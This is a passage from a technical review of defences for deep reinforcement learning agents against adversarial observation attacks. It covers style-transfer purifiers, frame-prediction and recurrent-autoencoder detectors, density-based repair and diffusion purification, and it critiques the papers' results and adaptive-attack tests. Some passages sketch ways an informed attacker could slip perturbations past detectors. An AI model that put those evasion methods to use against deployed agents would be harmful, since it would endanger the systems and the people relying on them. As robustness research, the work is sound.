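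A defender who computes the attacks has matched pairs of clean and attacked observations, and can close this gap by adding the distance between $s$ and $G_c(E_a(\tilde s))$ to the loss. This added term is the denoising autoencoder's loss, and the discriminator discourages blurred averages.

When the agent is running, UNIT's encoder has to be chosen according to the style of each picture, but there is no label showing whether a frame has been attacked. If every observation goes through $E_a$, then in normal operation that encoder receives clean frames, which it wasn't trained on unless the defender included them. A detector could choose the encoder, but then its mistakes would affect the agent too. StarGAN, a later translation network that several of the methods below use, avoids the choice by using a single generator that takes a picture and a label for the target style. A purifier built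 this way could always use the clean style as its target, and with suitable training it would leave clean frames almost unchanged.

### Does an attack have a style?

Rain affects all street scenes in similar ways, but attacked observations resemble one another only to the extent that the attacks do. The fast gradient sign method moves nearly every pixel up or down by exactly ε, which gives the frame a recognisable texture, while PGD can change many pixels by less than ε. The signs of the changes also depend on the policy's gradients, so retraining the policy changes the pattern. The generator therefore learns an attacked style that reflects the typical effect of one set of attacks, at certain budgets, on one policy.

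A denoising autoencoder trained on one attack has the same limitation. The generator might still remove the speckle from an attack with a larger budget, because stronger speckle on a plain background is easier to spot, but the training losses don't ensure it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, concludes that most defences mainly suit specific types of attack and cannot protect against all known and unknown ones. Testing whether a generator has learned anything more general than how to undo its training attack requires changing the attack algorithm, the budget and the policy separately.

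Training on a wider range of attacks would help only with attacks that leave the content alone. The fake ball that Huang and colleagues' attack drew in Pong is content, so a generator that preserves content well should redraw it too. Other attackers try to remove the difference in style between false and real observations. Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker that uses its own generator and discriminator to make false observations look real. As these observations become more like real ones, a style-transfer purifier has less to translate.

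### Redrawing observations while the policy learns

A generator can also change the style of observations during training, so that the policy learns to choose the same action whatever the style. The developer discards the generator once training ends, so this is robust training rather than purification.

This approach was developed to solve a different problem. An agent that learns from pixels may come to rely on details irrelevant to the task, such as the background colour. Some agents score well in training by following the scoreboard or timer and ignoring much of the rest of the screen, then fail when the level changes. Researchers often measure this with Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates each level's layout and appearance. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels drawn from the game's full range, nearly all of them new to it.

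*Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization* (Rahman and Xue, 2022) introduced Thinker, which first collects frames with a random policy. An image network trained on ordinary photographs reduces each frame to 1,000 numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these to sort the frames into groups, normally three. Thinker treats each group as a style, so the frames don't need manual labels.

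StarGAN then learns to redraw a frame x in the style of any group k, producing $G(x,k)$. Its discriminator has two outputs, one for whether a frame is real and one for which group it belongs to. The generator's loss is

$$\mathcal L_G = \mathcal L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal L_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\,\lVert x - G(G(x,k),k')\rVert_1 ,$$

where k′ is the frame's original group. The first term falls when the result looks real, the second when the discriminator assigns it to the right group, and the third when the trip back to the original style recovers the frame. Rahman and Xue set the weights to $\lambda_{cls}=1$ and $\lambda_{rec}=10$. During reinforcement learning, the generator redraws each observation in the style of another group chosen at random, and PPO trains the policy on the redrawn versions.

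Thinker depends on the same separation of style from content as RL-VAEGAN. Its clustering uses only visual features, not reward. If one group mostly contains levels with many enemies, the number of enemies becomes part of its "style", and the generator may add or remove enemies. Changing colours and textures is still less destructive than cropping, a common way to vary training data, because cropping can remove the part of the screen that matters. In the game Dodgeball, random cropping made PPO much worse on new levels, while Thinker improved it. Rahman and Xue report that, across the four Procgen games in the study, Thinker did better overall than PPO alone, PPO with cropping and PPO with random patches blotted out.

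### A generator that opposes the policy

Thinker's generator has no information about the policy, so much of its redrawing may concern details that the policy already ignores. Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned training into a contest. In their method, ARPO, the generator looks for style changes that alter the agent's choice of action, and the policy learns to resist them. The two networks minimise

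$$\mathcal L_{policy} = \mathcal L_{RL} + \beta_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi(\cdot\mid x')\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{generator} = \mathcal L_G - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi(\cdot\mid x')\big].$$

Here x is the real observation, x′ the redrawn one, $\mathcal L_{RL}$ the ordinary PPO loss and $\mathcal L_G$ the StarGAN loss above. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the policy's action probabilities are the same for x and x′, and grows as they move apart. It has opposite signs in the two losses, so training the generator increases it and training the policy decreases it. If the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on the real frame, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the redrawn one, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. Rahman and Xue set both β values to 20, so this frame adds about 4.5 to the policy's loss.

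Unlike Thinker, ARPO computes the PPO loss on the original observations and uses redrawn ones only in the KL term. The PPO loss keeps the policy from making the KL term zero by ignoring its input.

SA-DQN's penalty has a similar purpose, but it covers every perturbation within a fixed budget, whereas ARPO covers only the images its generator produces. Those images can differ from the original by far more than a normal attack budget allows. For example, a new background colour may change thousands of pixels by 100 grey levels.

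Training the generator to increase the divergence also gives it an incentive to change details that determine the best action. If it moves an enemy from the left of the agent to the right, the best action changes and the divergence rises sharply. Only the StarGAN losses discourage such changes, and wherever they fail, the KL term trains the policy to act as if the enemy's position didn't matter. In the sample translations that Rahman and Xue published, the generator keeps most of the game intact but changes the texture of important objects as well as the background.

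### Results on unfamiliar levels

Rahman and Xue trained ARPO for 20 million steps on each of the 16 Procgen games, with three runs per game. They compared it with plain PPO and with RAD, which here means PPO trained on frames with a coloured patch over a random area. Each cell below gives the average score on the training levels, then on the full range of levels.

| Game | ARPO | PPO | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
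| Miner | 10.62 / 6.45 | 7.87 / 5.95 | 6.59 / 5.40 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.78 / 5.46 | 6.14 / 4.77 | 5.12 / 4.54 |
| Maze | 9.09 / 5.37 | 7.77 / 4.79 | 6.26 / 5.49 |
| CoinRun | 8.54 / 7.01 | 9.57 / 8.53 | 9.15 / 7.93 |
| StarPilot | 24.61 / 21.86 | 26.17 / 26.56 | 27.36 / 27.28 |
| BossFight | 4.11 / 2.88 | 6.87 / 6.40 | 7.97 / 7.17 |

ARPO had the highest average on the training levels in ten of the 16 games. On the full range of levels, plain PPO came first in seven games, ARPO in five and RAD in four. Rahman and Xue overstate this result when they write that ARPO beat both alternatives in almost half the games. They also write that ARPO narrowed the gap between training and test performance, but their own figures show a wider gap for ARPO than for plain PPO in 14 of the 16 games. In some of these, such as Miner, that is partly because ARPO did so much better in training. In BossFight and StarPilot,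 ARPO did worse than PPO on the training levels and its performance still dropped more on the new ones. A generator that altered content could cause such a drop, though the experiments don't isolate the reason. With three runs per game, many of the smaller differences could also be chance.

ARPO did better in a test where the changes are closer to purely stylistic. The Distracting Control Suite gives simulated robots a camera view in which videos play in the background or the robot's colour changes, and the test videos differ from those used in training. When a two-legged robot had to walk, ARPO scored higher than PPO with both kinds of distraction, although results varied widely between runs. On a running task the two were about equal, but PPO had barely learned to run, which left ARPO little to improve.

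### Style as two numbers per channel

Lee, Ahn and Park, in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of contest without redrawing any pictures. Their method, SAR, changes the features that the policy's own image encoder computes. These features form channels, each a grid of numbers showing where on the screen some visual pattern appears. Earlier work on style transfer had found that the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel capture much of an image's colour and texture. SAR replaces both:

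$$z_{adv} = \gamma_{adv}(z)\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \beta_{adv}(z).$$

A small generator sets a new spread $\gamma_{adv}$ and mean $\beta_{adv}$ for each channel to change the agent's action probabilities. The change is again measured by a KL term, which the policy is trained to reduce. A second branch mixes the styles of different frames from the same training batch. Unlike the generator, which can create new styles, this branch only interpolates between styles the agent has already seen.

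This defines style precisely. Within a channel, SAR applies the same scaling and shift at every position, so it cannot move a single enemy. This is a much tighter restriction than ARPO's, which relies on a discriminator and a round trip to preserve the content. Lee and colleagues compared SAR with six other methods on eight Procgen games, choosing four whose training and test levels look very different and four where the difference is smaller. SAR had the best score in three games and was among the top three in seven.

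Style changes defined this way are also much more limited than an attack. With 32 channels, SAR's generator controls 64 numbers per frame, while an attacker who perturbs a typical Atari input controls 28,224. A policy that is unaffected by every change of colour and texture SAR can produce may still react strongly to a faint pattern of pixels.

The experiments on Thinker, ARPO and SAR tested agents in unfamiliar visual environments, not against an attacker. Procgen's levels and the background videos are not chosen to exploit an agent's weaknesses, so the average score over many of them measures how well the agent handles ordinary change. An attacker searches for the worst case for that particular agent. Scores under these two conditions can differ as much as undefended agents' scores did between random noise and PA-AD.

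ARPO may still give some protection. Its generator follows the policy's gradients, as a gradient attack does, and could learn to add small harmful patterns as it changes colours. The policy would then train against something like an attack. Attacking trained ARPO and PPO agents with PGD and PA-AD would test this.

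## Detecting an attack from the sequence of observations, then denoising

A robot's joint moves smoothly, so its past angles limit what the next one can be. When a single reading could equally mean 10 or 14 degrees, a denoising autoencoder outputs the average, 12. But if the last two readings were 6 and 8 degrees, the joint is turning by about 2 degrees per step, and 10 is much more likely. A purifier that uses past readings can therefore correct some false readings that look valid on their own.

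History also makes attacks easier to detect. In statistical terms, a detector chooses between two hypotheses, normal operation and attack. Let $P_n(\tilde s_t)$ and $P_a(\tilde s_t)$ be the probability of the observation at step t under each hypothesis, given everything the agent observed and did before. The best possible test raises an alarm when

$$\sum_t \log\frac{P_a(\tilde s_t)}{P_n(\tilde s_t)} > T .$$

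This sum accumulates small signs of an attack. If each observation is only 1.5 times as likely under attack as in normal operation, ten such observations in a row are together about 58 times as likely. Raising the threshold T gives fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

Defenders rarely know $P_a$, because the attacker chooses it, so practical detectors measure only how unlikely an observation is in normal operation. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested an existing detector that learns a task's normal dynamics from unattacked runs, and added up its anomaly scores over time. With the threshold set for 3% false alarms, it detected close to 100% of conventional attacks with large budgets on simulated control tasks. But it cannot detect a false sequence that follows the normal dynamics exactly.

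An agent can't wait for evidence to accumulate before it acts, so it must judge each observation as it arrives and have something else to act on if the observation looks wrong.

### Predicting the next frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict each game frame from the previous frames and the agent's actions. When the next frame arrives, the policy processes both the received version $\tilde s_t$ and the predicted version $\hat s_t$. The defence raises an alarm if the two lead to sufficiently different action probabilities:

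$$\sum_a \left|\pi(a\mid\tilde s_t)-\pi(a\mid\hat s_t)\right| > H .$$

After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame. Because the test compares actions instead of pixels, the prediction can be slightly wrong as long as its errors don't change what the agent does.

Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames per game without using any attacks. They then tested it in five Atari games against three gradient attacks with a budget of 0.003, which is less than one grey level. When half the frames were attacked, the method compared favourably with three single-frame detectors, including an autoencoder. Agents also kept scoring well when a large share of frames were attacked. In Pong, detection was worse when the predictor was less accurate.

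The predictor's input can include attacked frames. Lin and colleagues expected this to do little harm, because the attacker computed the perturbations to fool the policy and didn't know about the predictor. They also argued that an informed attacker would have to start several frames earlier, and that no existing predictor could produce a frame that was adversarial for another network.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) tests the same defence against patterns that stay fixed while the game changes. The attacker computes the pattern in advance, or from the first frames of an episode, and then adds it to each frame that follows. The table shows average scores for DQN agents at a budget of 0.01, without and then with the defence.

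| Attack | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 21 | 34 / 32 |
| Fast gradient sign method, with a new pattern for each input | −21 / 21 | 0 / 32.6 |
| UAP-S: small fixed patterns, one for each of the four input frames | −21 / 0.7 | 2.1 / 22.9 |
| UAP-O: one small fixed pattern for all frames | −19.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 25.8 |
| OSFW: patterns from the gradients of an episode's first frames | −20 / −19.7 | 2.0 / 24.1 |
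| OSFW(U): patterns from the gradients of frames collected beforehand | −21 / −21 | 0.5 / 20.9 |

The defence fully restored the Pong score under the fast gradient sign method but had no effect against OSFW(U). The paper notes that detection depends on the predictor's accuracy and the choice of threshold. Another possible reason for the failure is that a fixed pattern is easy to predict. A network that copies the unchanging parts of the screen may copy the pattern too, so the policy would make the same mistake on the predicted and observed frames and the defence would miss the attack. That would weaken Lin and colleagues' argument about predictors, although it doesn't explain why UAP-O, which repeats most exactly, did less damage than OSFW(U).

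### Two recurrent autoencoders

Xiong and colleagues compare observations directly. Their defence has two networks, a detector that checks whether the latest observation is false and a denoiser that replaces it if it is. Both are VAEs built from gated recurrent units, which carry a memory from one step to the next and learn how much of it to keep. The encoder and decoder have separate memories, so the code for an observation also depends on earlier observations.

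The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences, which Xiong and colleagues recorded by running the trained policy without an attacker. Training maximises

$$\mathcal L_{det}=\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(s_t\mid z_t,h^z_t)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid s_t,h^s_t)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(\mu_t,I)\big),$$

where $h^s_t$ and $h^z_t$ are the memories of the encoder q and the decoder p. These are the usual VAE terms for reconstruction and for the code, with one change. The expected code has a learned mean $\mu_t$ that depends on the sequence, instead of a mean of zero, so it can change as the robot moves through its stride.

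If $s'_t$ is the detector's reconstruction of the received observation, the alarm rule is

$$\max_i\left|\tilde s_{t,i}-s'_{t,i}\right|>C .$$

Using the largest error instead of the average lets one implausible reading trigger the alarm. On Ant, averaging the errors of all 111 readings would hide it.

The denoiser has the same structure and nearly the same objective, except that its encoder receives $\bar s_t$, which may be clean or attacked, while the target is always the true state:

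$$\mathcal L_{den}=\mathbb E_{q'}\big[\log p'(s_t\mid z_t,h^z_t)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q'(z_t\mid \bar s_t,h^{\bar s}_t)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(\mu_t,I)\big).$$

Xiong and colleagues created the attacked observations by perturbing recorded ones offline. They used the maximal action difference attack (which they call the opposite attack) and the attack on Q (the Q-function attack). Both need only a recorded observation and the trained networks, so the training data can be produced without attacking a moving robot. However, the recordings contain only normal movement, and a real attack that succeeds even briefly can make the robot stumble into true states that neither network has learned to reproduce.

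An optional regulariser trains the denoiser to keep the agent's action stable. It treats the denoiser and the policy as one network, $\pi_{den}(s)=\pi(den(s))$, computes an opposite attack A(s) on the combination, and penalises the resulting change in action. For TD3, an algorithm whose policies always choose the same action in the same state, the penalty is

$$R=\lVert \pi_{den}(A(s))-\pi_{den}(s)\rVert_2 .$$

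For PPO, $R$ is the squared change scaled by the policy's spread. Training updates only the denoiser's weights. The paper adds $R$ to $\mathcal L_{den}$, but $\mathcal L_{den}$ should rise and $R$ should fall, so training has to maximise $\mathcal L_{den}-R$.

The denoiser runs only after the detector raises an alarm because its output is never exact. On Hopper, its average error per reading under attack was 0.018 to 0.038, while the attacker could change each reading by at most 0.075. Errors of that size on every clean observation could reduce the agent's reward. The detector normally lets clean observations reach the policy unchanged.

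### Results against an unaware attacker

The experiments covered five MuJoCo tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Humanoid (which has 376 readings). Xiong and colleagues tested a TD3 policy and a PPO policy on each task, using the two attacks from training and two others. In the "optimal" attack, a learned attacker chooses the perturbations. In the "enchanting" attack, a planner finds a sequence of harmful actions, and the attacker perturbs each observation so that the agent takes the next action in the sequence. To limit the number of perturbations, the attacks perturbed observations only when the policy's value estimate was low, for example when a robot was about to fall.

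The table lists rewards for six of the ten agents, without and with the defence. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence.

| Agent | No attack | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,607 / 3,506 | 390 / 2,219 | 960 / 3,328 | 267 / 2,814 | 1,629 / 3,287 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,007 / 3,980 | 241 / 1,785 | 3,510 / 4,737 | −38 / 1,393 | 1,582 / 1,741 |
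| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,790 / 8,935 | 1,770 / 8,946 | 1,603 / 8,471 | 1,017 / 8,174 | 1,802 / 8,838 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,805 / 5,804 | 603 / 3,516 | −46 / 2,137 | −893 / 2,809 | 522 / 4,729 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,698 / 5,538 | −351 / 5,404 | −157 / 1,042 | 558 / 4,574 | 196 / 5,497 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,531 / 5,438 | 431 / 4,849 | 454 / 4,042 | 585 / 5,130 | 420 / 5,125 |

The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of agent and attack, but by very different amounts. It restored the TD3 agent on HalfCheetah almost completely, while the PPO agent on Ant recovered only 18% of its normal reward under the Q-function attack. The denoiser's errors were about as small for the two attacks it had never trained on as for the two it had, so it had learned more than just to undo its training attacks. However, all four attacks used the same budget on a given task.

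Every agent kept at least 91% of its clean reward. The detector classified 95% to 99% of clean observations correctly, which means 10 to 50 false alarms in a run of 1,000 steps. A false alarm does little harm, because it only replaces a true observation with a close approximation. Missing an attack is worse, so Xiong and colleagues first set the threshold to miss almost no attacks, then looked for the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The highest miss rate was 8%, for the TD3 agent on Humanoid. Choosing the threshold this way requires examples of attacks, so the detector might miss new attacks more often.

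Xiong and colleagues also compared their defence with the robust training method ATLA. They used one ATLA agent for each of five tasks and compared it with both a TD3 and a PPO policy defended by the purifier, which gives ten comparisons. The purifier led to higher reward than ATLA in six of the ten when averaged over the four attacks, and in five under the most damaging attack. ATLA trains its agents with PPO, so the PPO policies are the closer comparison. With those policies, the purifier's average was higher on only two of the five tasks, Hopper and Walker2d.

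The attackers' knowledge also differed. The attacks on Xiong and colleagues' agents ignored the defence, whereas an attack computed on ATLA's policy targets the entire defended agent because ATLA has no separate purifier.

### The adaptive test

Xiong and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knows about it. They replaced $\pi(\tilde s)$ with $\pi(den(\tilde s))$ in the attacks' objectives and added the detector's reconstruction error, which the attacker should keep small to avoid an alarm. For the optimal attack, they trained the attacker with the defence in place.

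Compared with the unaware attacks, these adaptive attacks lowered the agent's reward in 16 of the 40 cases, raised it in 23 and left it unchanged in one. The largest fall was 28%, from 3,516 to about 2,530, for the TD3 agent on Ant under the opposite attack. The largest rise was 63%, from 2,219 to about 3,620, for the TD3 agent on Hopper under the same attack. That is slightly more than the agent earned without an attack.

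A rise like this suggests that the attack was weak rather than that the defence was strong. As with vector quantization on Reacher, an informed attacker could have used the attack that ignores the defence, so the TD3 agent on Hopper earns at most 2,219 against a fully informed attacker who uses the opposite attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checking that adaptive attacks do more damage than any others.

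The purifier still outperforms ATLA in six of ten averages when we take the lower of the two results for each attack. This comparison is less informative if the adaptive attacks were weak, and several details suggest that they were.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises partly to the need to fool the policy and the detector at once. That constraint is real, but the attack seems to have made it harder to meet than necessary, because it optimises a perturbation to avoid an alarm while also misleading $\pi(den(\tilde s))$. If the detector raises no alarm, the agent acts on $\pi(\tilde s)$ and never uses the denoiser's output. An attacker would do better to try two separate attacks, one that avoids the alarm and misleads the policy directly, and one that accepts the alarm and misleads the policy through the denoiser.

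The paper may also contain a sign error. The formulas in its appendix make the attacker maximise the detector's error, while in the main text the attacker is meant to reduce it. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments followed the formulas, the attacks were optimised to trigger the detector.

Their other explanation is that sampling the codes adds random noise to the gradients an attacker follows. An attacker can reduce this noise by averaging over many samples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends fixing the random numbers and repeating the attack. If the attack still fails, randomness was not the obstacle and the attack itself probably needs repair. Xiong and colleagues don't report this check. Luu and colleagues' results on Inverted Pendulum give little reason to expect much protection from sampling, since the agent with a VAE did worse under adaptive attack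 than the one with a plain autoencoder.

The reward also rose in five of the ten cases under the optimal attack. Noisy gradients are an even less likely explanation here, because a learned attacker doesn't need gradients through the defence. Too little training of the new attacker could explain the rise.

The clearest evidence comes from the two agents that lost reward under all four adaptive attacks. The TD3 agent on Ant lost 14% to 28%, and the PPO agent on Hopper lost 11% to 18%. In these cases the attacker gained something from knowing the defence, and a better attack might gain more. For instance, it could change the readings gradually so that each is consistent with the last, or use the detector's gradient to find false observations that look normal.

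### Repair from recorded transitions

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues avoid neural networks because attackers have repeatedly fooled neural detectors together with the models they protect. Their defence uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and the reward r.

1. The detector estimates how densely the recorded transitions cover the area around a new one. It raises an alarm if the density is lower than for any recorded transition, so setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks.
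2. After an alarm, the defence ignores the suspect s′ and finds the k recorded transitions whose s, a and r are most similar.
3. It replaces s′ with a weighted average of the next states in those transitions.

The printed formula makes the weights proportional to distance, which gives the least similar transitions the most influence. Presumably the weights should decrease with distance instead. The method also assumes that the agent still receives true rewards once deployed, which it often does not.

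The experiments used four small tasks, with policies stored in tables. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, perturbing half the observations at random cut the undefended agent's reward from 200 to 117. The defence fully restored the reward against this attack, but recovered almost nothing against one that perturbed observations whenever the agent's value estimate was high, which often meant many steps in a row. Each repair starts from the previous state, which may itself have been repaired, so errors accumulated until the detector began to fail.

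Testing the detector alone hid this kind of problem. Villanueva and colleagues first restored the exact true state after every alarm, and in that test a detector based on a mixture of Gaussian distributions made no mistakes on Cart Pole. With the same detector and the real repair method, the agent did worse than with no defence under all three attacks. They suggest that the detector had fitted the normal transitions so closely that it treated slightly inexact repairs as new attacks.

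These tests provide little evidence about optimised attacks. In three of the tasks the perturbations were random noise, and in the fourth they moved the agent's apparent position by one square. The attack strategies only determined when the perturbations were applied. Avoiding neural networks means an attacker has no easy gradient to use, but they could still search for a false state close to recorded ones.

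### Stopping instead of repairing

Some detectors don't need past observations. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues recorded the activations (the outputs of hidden units) inside the policy network during normal driving in a highway simulator, then trained eleven standard anomaly detectors on them. The attacks made the car brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. At the largest perturbation, eight of the detectors separated attacked steps from normal ones almost perfectly, and none scored below 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That perturbation was large, equivalent to moving nine readings from one end of their range to the other.

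The car stops in the emergency lane at the first alarm instead of trying to repair the observation. This greatly reduced crashes, but Pintor and colleagues set the threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of normal steps. A normal drive lasts at most 40 steps in the simulator, and a drive of that length would have a 98.5% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent. Alarms at neighbouring steps are probably related, which would lower that figure, but many normal drives would still end in an unnecessary stop. Some of the reduction in crashes may also come from false alarms, because a stopped car can't crash later in the same run. A threshold that allows fewer false alarms should work nearly as well against large perturbations, because most of the detectors separated these well from normal observations. Pintor and colleagues did not test an attack designed to keep the activations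 looking normal.

The 2021 paper on fixed patterns introduces a detector that uses only the agent's actions, not its observations or activations. It records how often each action follows each other action in normal play, then raises an alarm when the current episode's pattern differs too much for too long. In Pong it detected all five attacks without error, including those that defeated frame prediction. It was less reliable in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had seen enough actions. An attacker who strikes less often can also avoid it, but does less damage. Like the driving detector, it does not repair observations, and the paper proposes suspending the game before the agent loses.

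## Diffusion purification of game frames with a cautious policy

Diffusion purification treats every frame as noisy, attacked or not, and passes it through a network trained to remove noise from images of the game. It therefore doesn't rely on a detector, which would let through any attacked frame it missed.

### Adding noise, then removing it

The method comes from image classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced it under the name DiffPure. Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time, as *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) notes. To clean an attacked image $\tilde x$, DiffPure first jumps to step k of the forward process by adding all the noise up to that step at once:

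$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\xi,\qquad \bar\alpha_k=\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\beta_i),$$

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The diffusion model then works backwards from step k to step 1. Nie and colleagues describe this in continuous time. In the step-by-step version, each reverse step computes

$$x_{i-1}=\frac{x_i-b_i\,\xi_\theta(x_i,i)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_i}}+\sqrt{\beta_i}\,\zeta_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}} .$$

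Here $\xi_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $b_i$ sets how much of it to subtract, and $\zeta_i$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The classifier receives the final result, $x_0$. Neither network has to be trained on attacked images.

The choice of k involves a trade-off. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases, so more noise hides more of the attack. They also bound the distance between the clean image $x$ and the purified image $\hat x$. If η is the attacker's perturbation, then with high probability

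$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\le\lVert\eta\rVert+C_\delta\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_k}{\bar\alpha_k}}+\frac{C_s}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_k}.$$

$C_\delta$ depends on the number of pixels and the required probability, and $C_s$ depends on how large the model's corrections can be. The last two terms grow with the noise. The bound is smallest when there is no noise, so it describes the harm from too much noise but doesn't show that purification helps.

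In the Atari game Pong, any amount of noise that hides an attack of 15/255 on every pixel hides the ball even better. After noising, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a single frame and its attacked version is $\bar\alpha_k\lVert\eta\rVert^2/(2(1-\bar\alpha_k))$, which depends on the perturbation $\eta$ only through its length. The attack moves a frame more than twice as far as deleting the ball does. To restore the ball but not the attack, the denoising network must have learned that the game contains a ball and doesn't contain speckle.

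In Nie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best setting lay between 7.5% and 15% of the way through the forward process, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure classified 89.0% of clean images correctly and 70.6% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. The best robustly trained classifier of the same design that used no extra data classified 65.2% of attacked images correctly. The attacker in this test followed gradients through the whole purifier, although *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) later re-examined how well such tests measure robustness.

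Nie and colleagues also compared diffusion with other generative models as purifiers. The task was to tell whether the person in a photograph wore glasses. The attack had a budget of 16/255, approximated the purifier's gradient and averaged over its randomness. Accuracy under attack was 0% with a VAE, 75% with the best of three methods based on generative adversarial networks, and 90.6% with diffusion. On clean photographs, the VAE was the most accurate purifier, at 99.4% compared with 93.8% for diffusion.

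Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time tasks. This is a bigger problem for an agent than for a classifier, because an agent needs a clean frame before every action.

### Four candidate frames and one cautious action

Sun and Zheng applied diffusion purification to game-playing agents in DP-DQN (diffusion-assisted pessimistic DQN). The method relies on pixel attacks mostly producing invalid frames. In Pong, for example, every frame has a white bar with a grey value of 236. A PGD attack with a budget of 15/255 can change the bar's pixels to values between 221 and 251, which never happens in the real game. A diffusion model trained on clean frames can learn to restore them to 236. Sun and Zheng trained theirs on 30 recorded runs of an ordinary agent playing without attacks.

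They built two versions. DP-DQN-O uses a standard diffusion model and, unlike DiffPure, adds no noise before denoising. It treats the attacked frame as already noisy and starts the reverse process at step 10 for attack budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, or at step 30 for 15/255. In a common noise schedule, where β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, the noise at these steps is about 6 and 14 grey levels. If DP-DQN-O uses a similar schedule, the attacker's changes are smaller than the noise the network is trained to remove at the two lower budgets, and about the same size at 15/255.

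DP-DQN-F, the faster version, uses progressive distillation, which repeatedly trains a new model to do in one step what the previous model did in two. Four rounds reduce 1,024 steps to 64, so each step replaces 16 of the original ones. This version does add some noise before denoising.

Because the reverse process is random, running it again on the same frame gives a slightly different result. DP-DQN produces a set M of four candidate true frames and chooses the action whose worst value over the candidates is highest:

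$$a=\arg\max_{a}\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a).$$

Suppose moving up has a value of 0.9 in three of the candidates and −0.8 in the fourth, while staying put has a value of 0.1 in all four. Moving up has the higher average, 0.475, but the agent stays put because that has the higher worst-case value. If the true frame is among the candidates, the chosen action's value in that frame is at least its worst-case value, to the extent that the Q-network is accurate. If the ball is missing from all four candidates, the cautious rule doesn't help. When the candidates are almost identical, the rule picks the same action as an ordinary DQN would.

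Training starts from a DQN that has already learned the game without attacks and continues for another million frames. Each step runs as follows.

1. PGD perturbs the true frame.
2. The diffusion model turns the perturbed frame into four candidates, and the agent takes the cautious action, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
3. The diffusion model also purifies the true frames from before and after the action. The algorithm stores these purified versions instead of the originals.
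4. The Q-network moves its estimate for a stored frame and action towards $R+\gamma\max_{a'}\min_{m}Q'(m,a')$, where R is the reward and Q′ is an older copy of the network.

In the fourth step, the algorithm as printed takes the candidates from the current frame, although Q-learning needs the value of the next frame. This is probably an indexing mistake in the paper.

Storing purified frames accustoms the Q-network to the purifier's errors. If the diffusion model always blurs the paddle slightly, the network learns to play with a blurred paddle. The purifier then only has to map a clean frame and its attacked version to nearly the same picture, as with the rounding methods that Luu and colleagues tested. In Pong, purification brought the two closer together at all three budgets. However, because DP-DQN combines a purifier with robust training, it can't simply be added to a finished agent,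 and each new policy needs its own training.

### What the theorem on pessimism assumes

Sun and Zheng also limit how much reward a cautious agent can lose. Their theorem covers a simpler algorithm that stores Q in a table and considers every state within ε of the observation, instead of four samples from a diffusion model. The attacker can move the observation by ε, and the worst state the agent considers can be another ε away, so the agent may plan for a state 2ε from the true one. After many rounds of the algorithm, the gap between the best action values without an attack, $Q^*$, and the values the cautious policy achieves under attack, $\tilde Q$, is at most

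$$\lVert Q^*-\tilde Q\rVert_\infty\le\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=2\epsilon\gamma\left(l_r+l_p\,|S|\,\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The theorem assumes that rewards never exceed $R_{max}$. It also assumes that moving the state by a distance d changes the reward by at most $l_r d$ and the probability of any particular next state by at most $l_p d$. |S| is the number of states.

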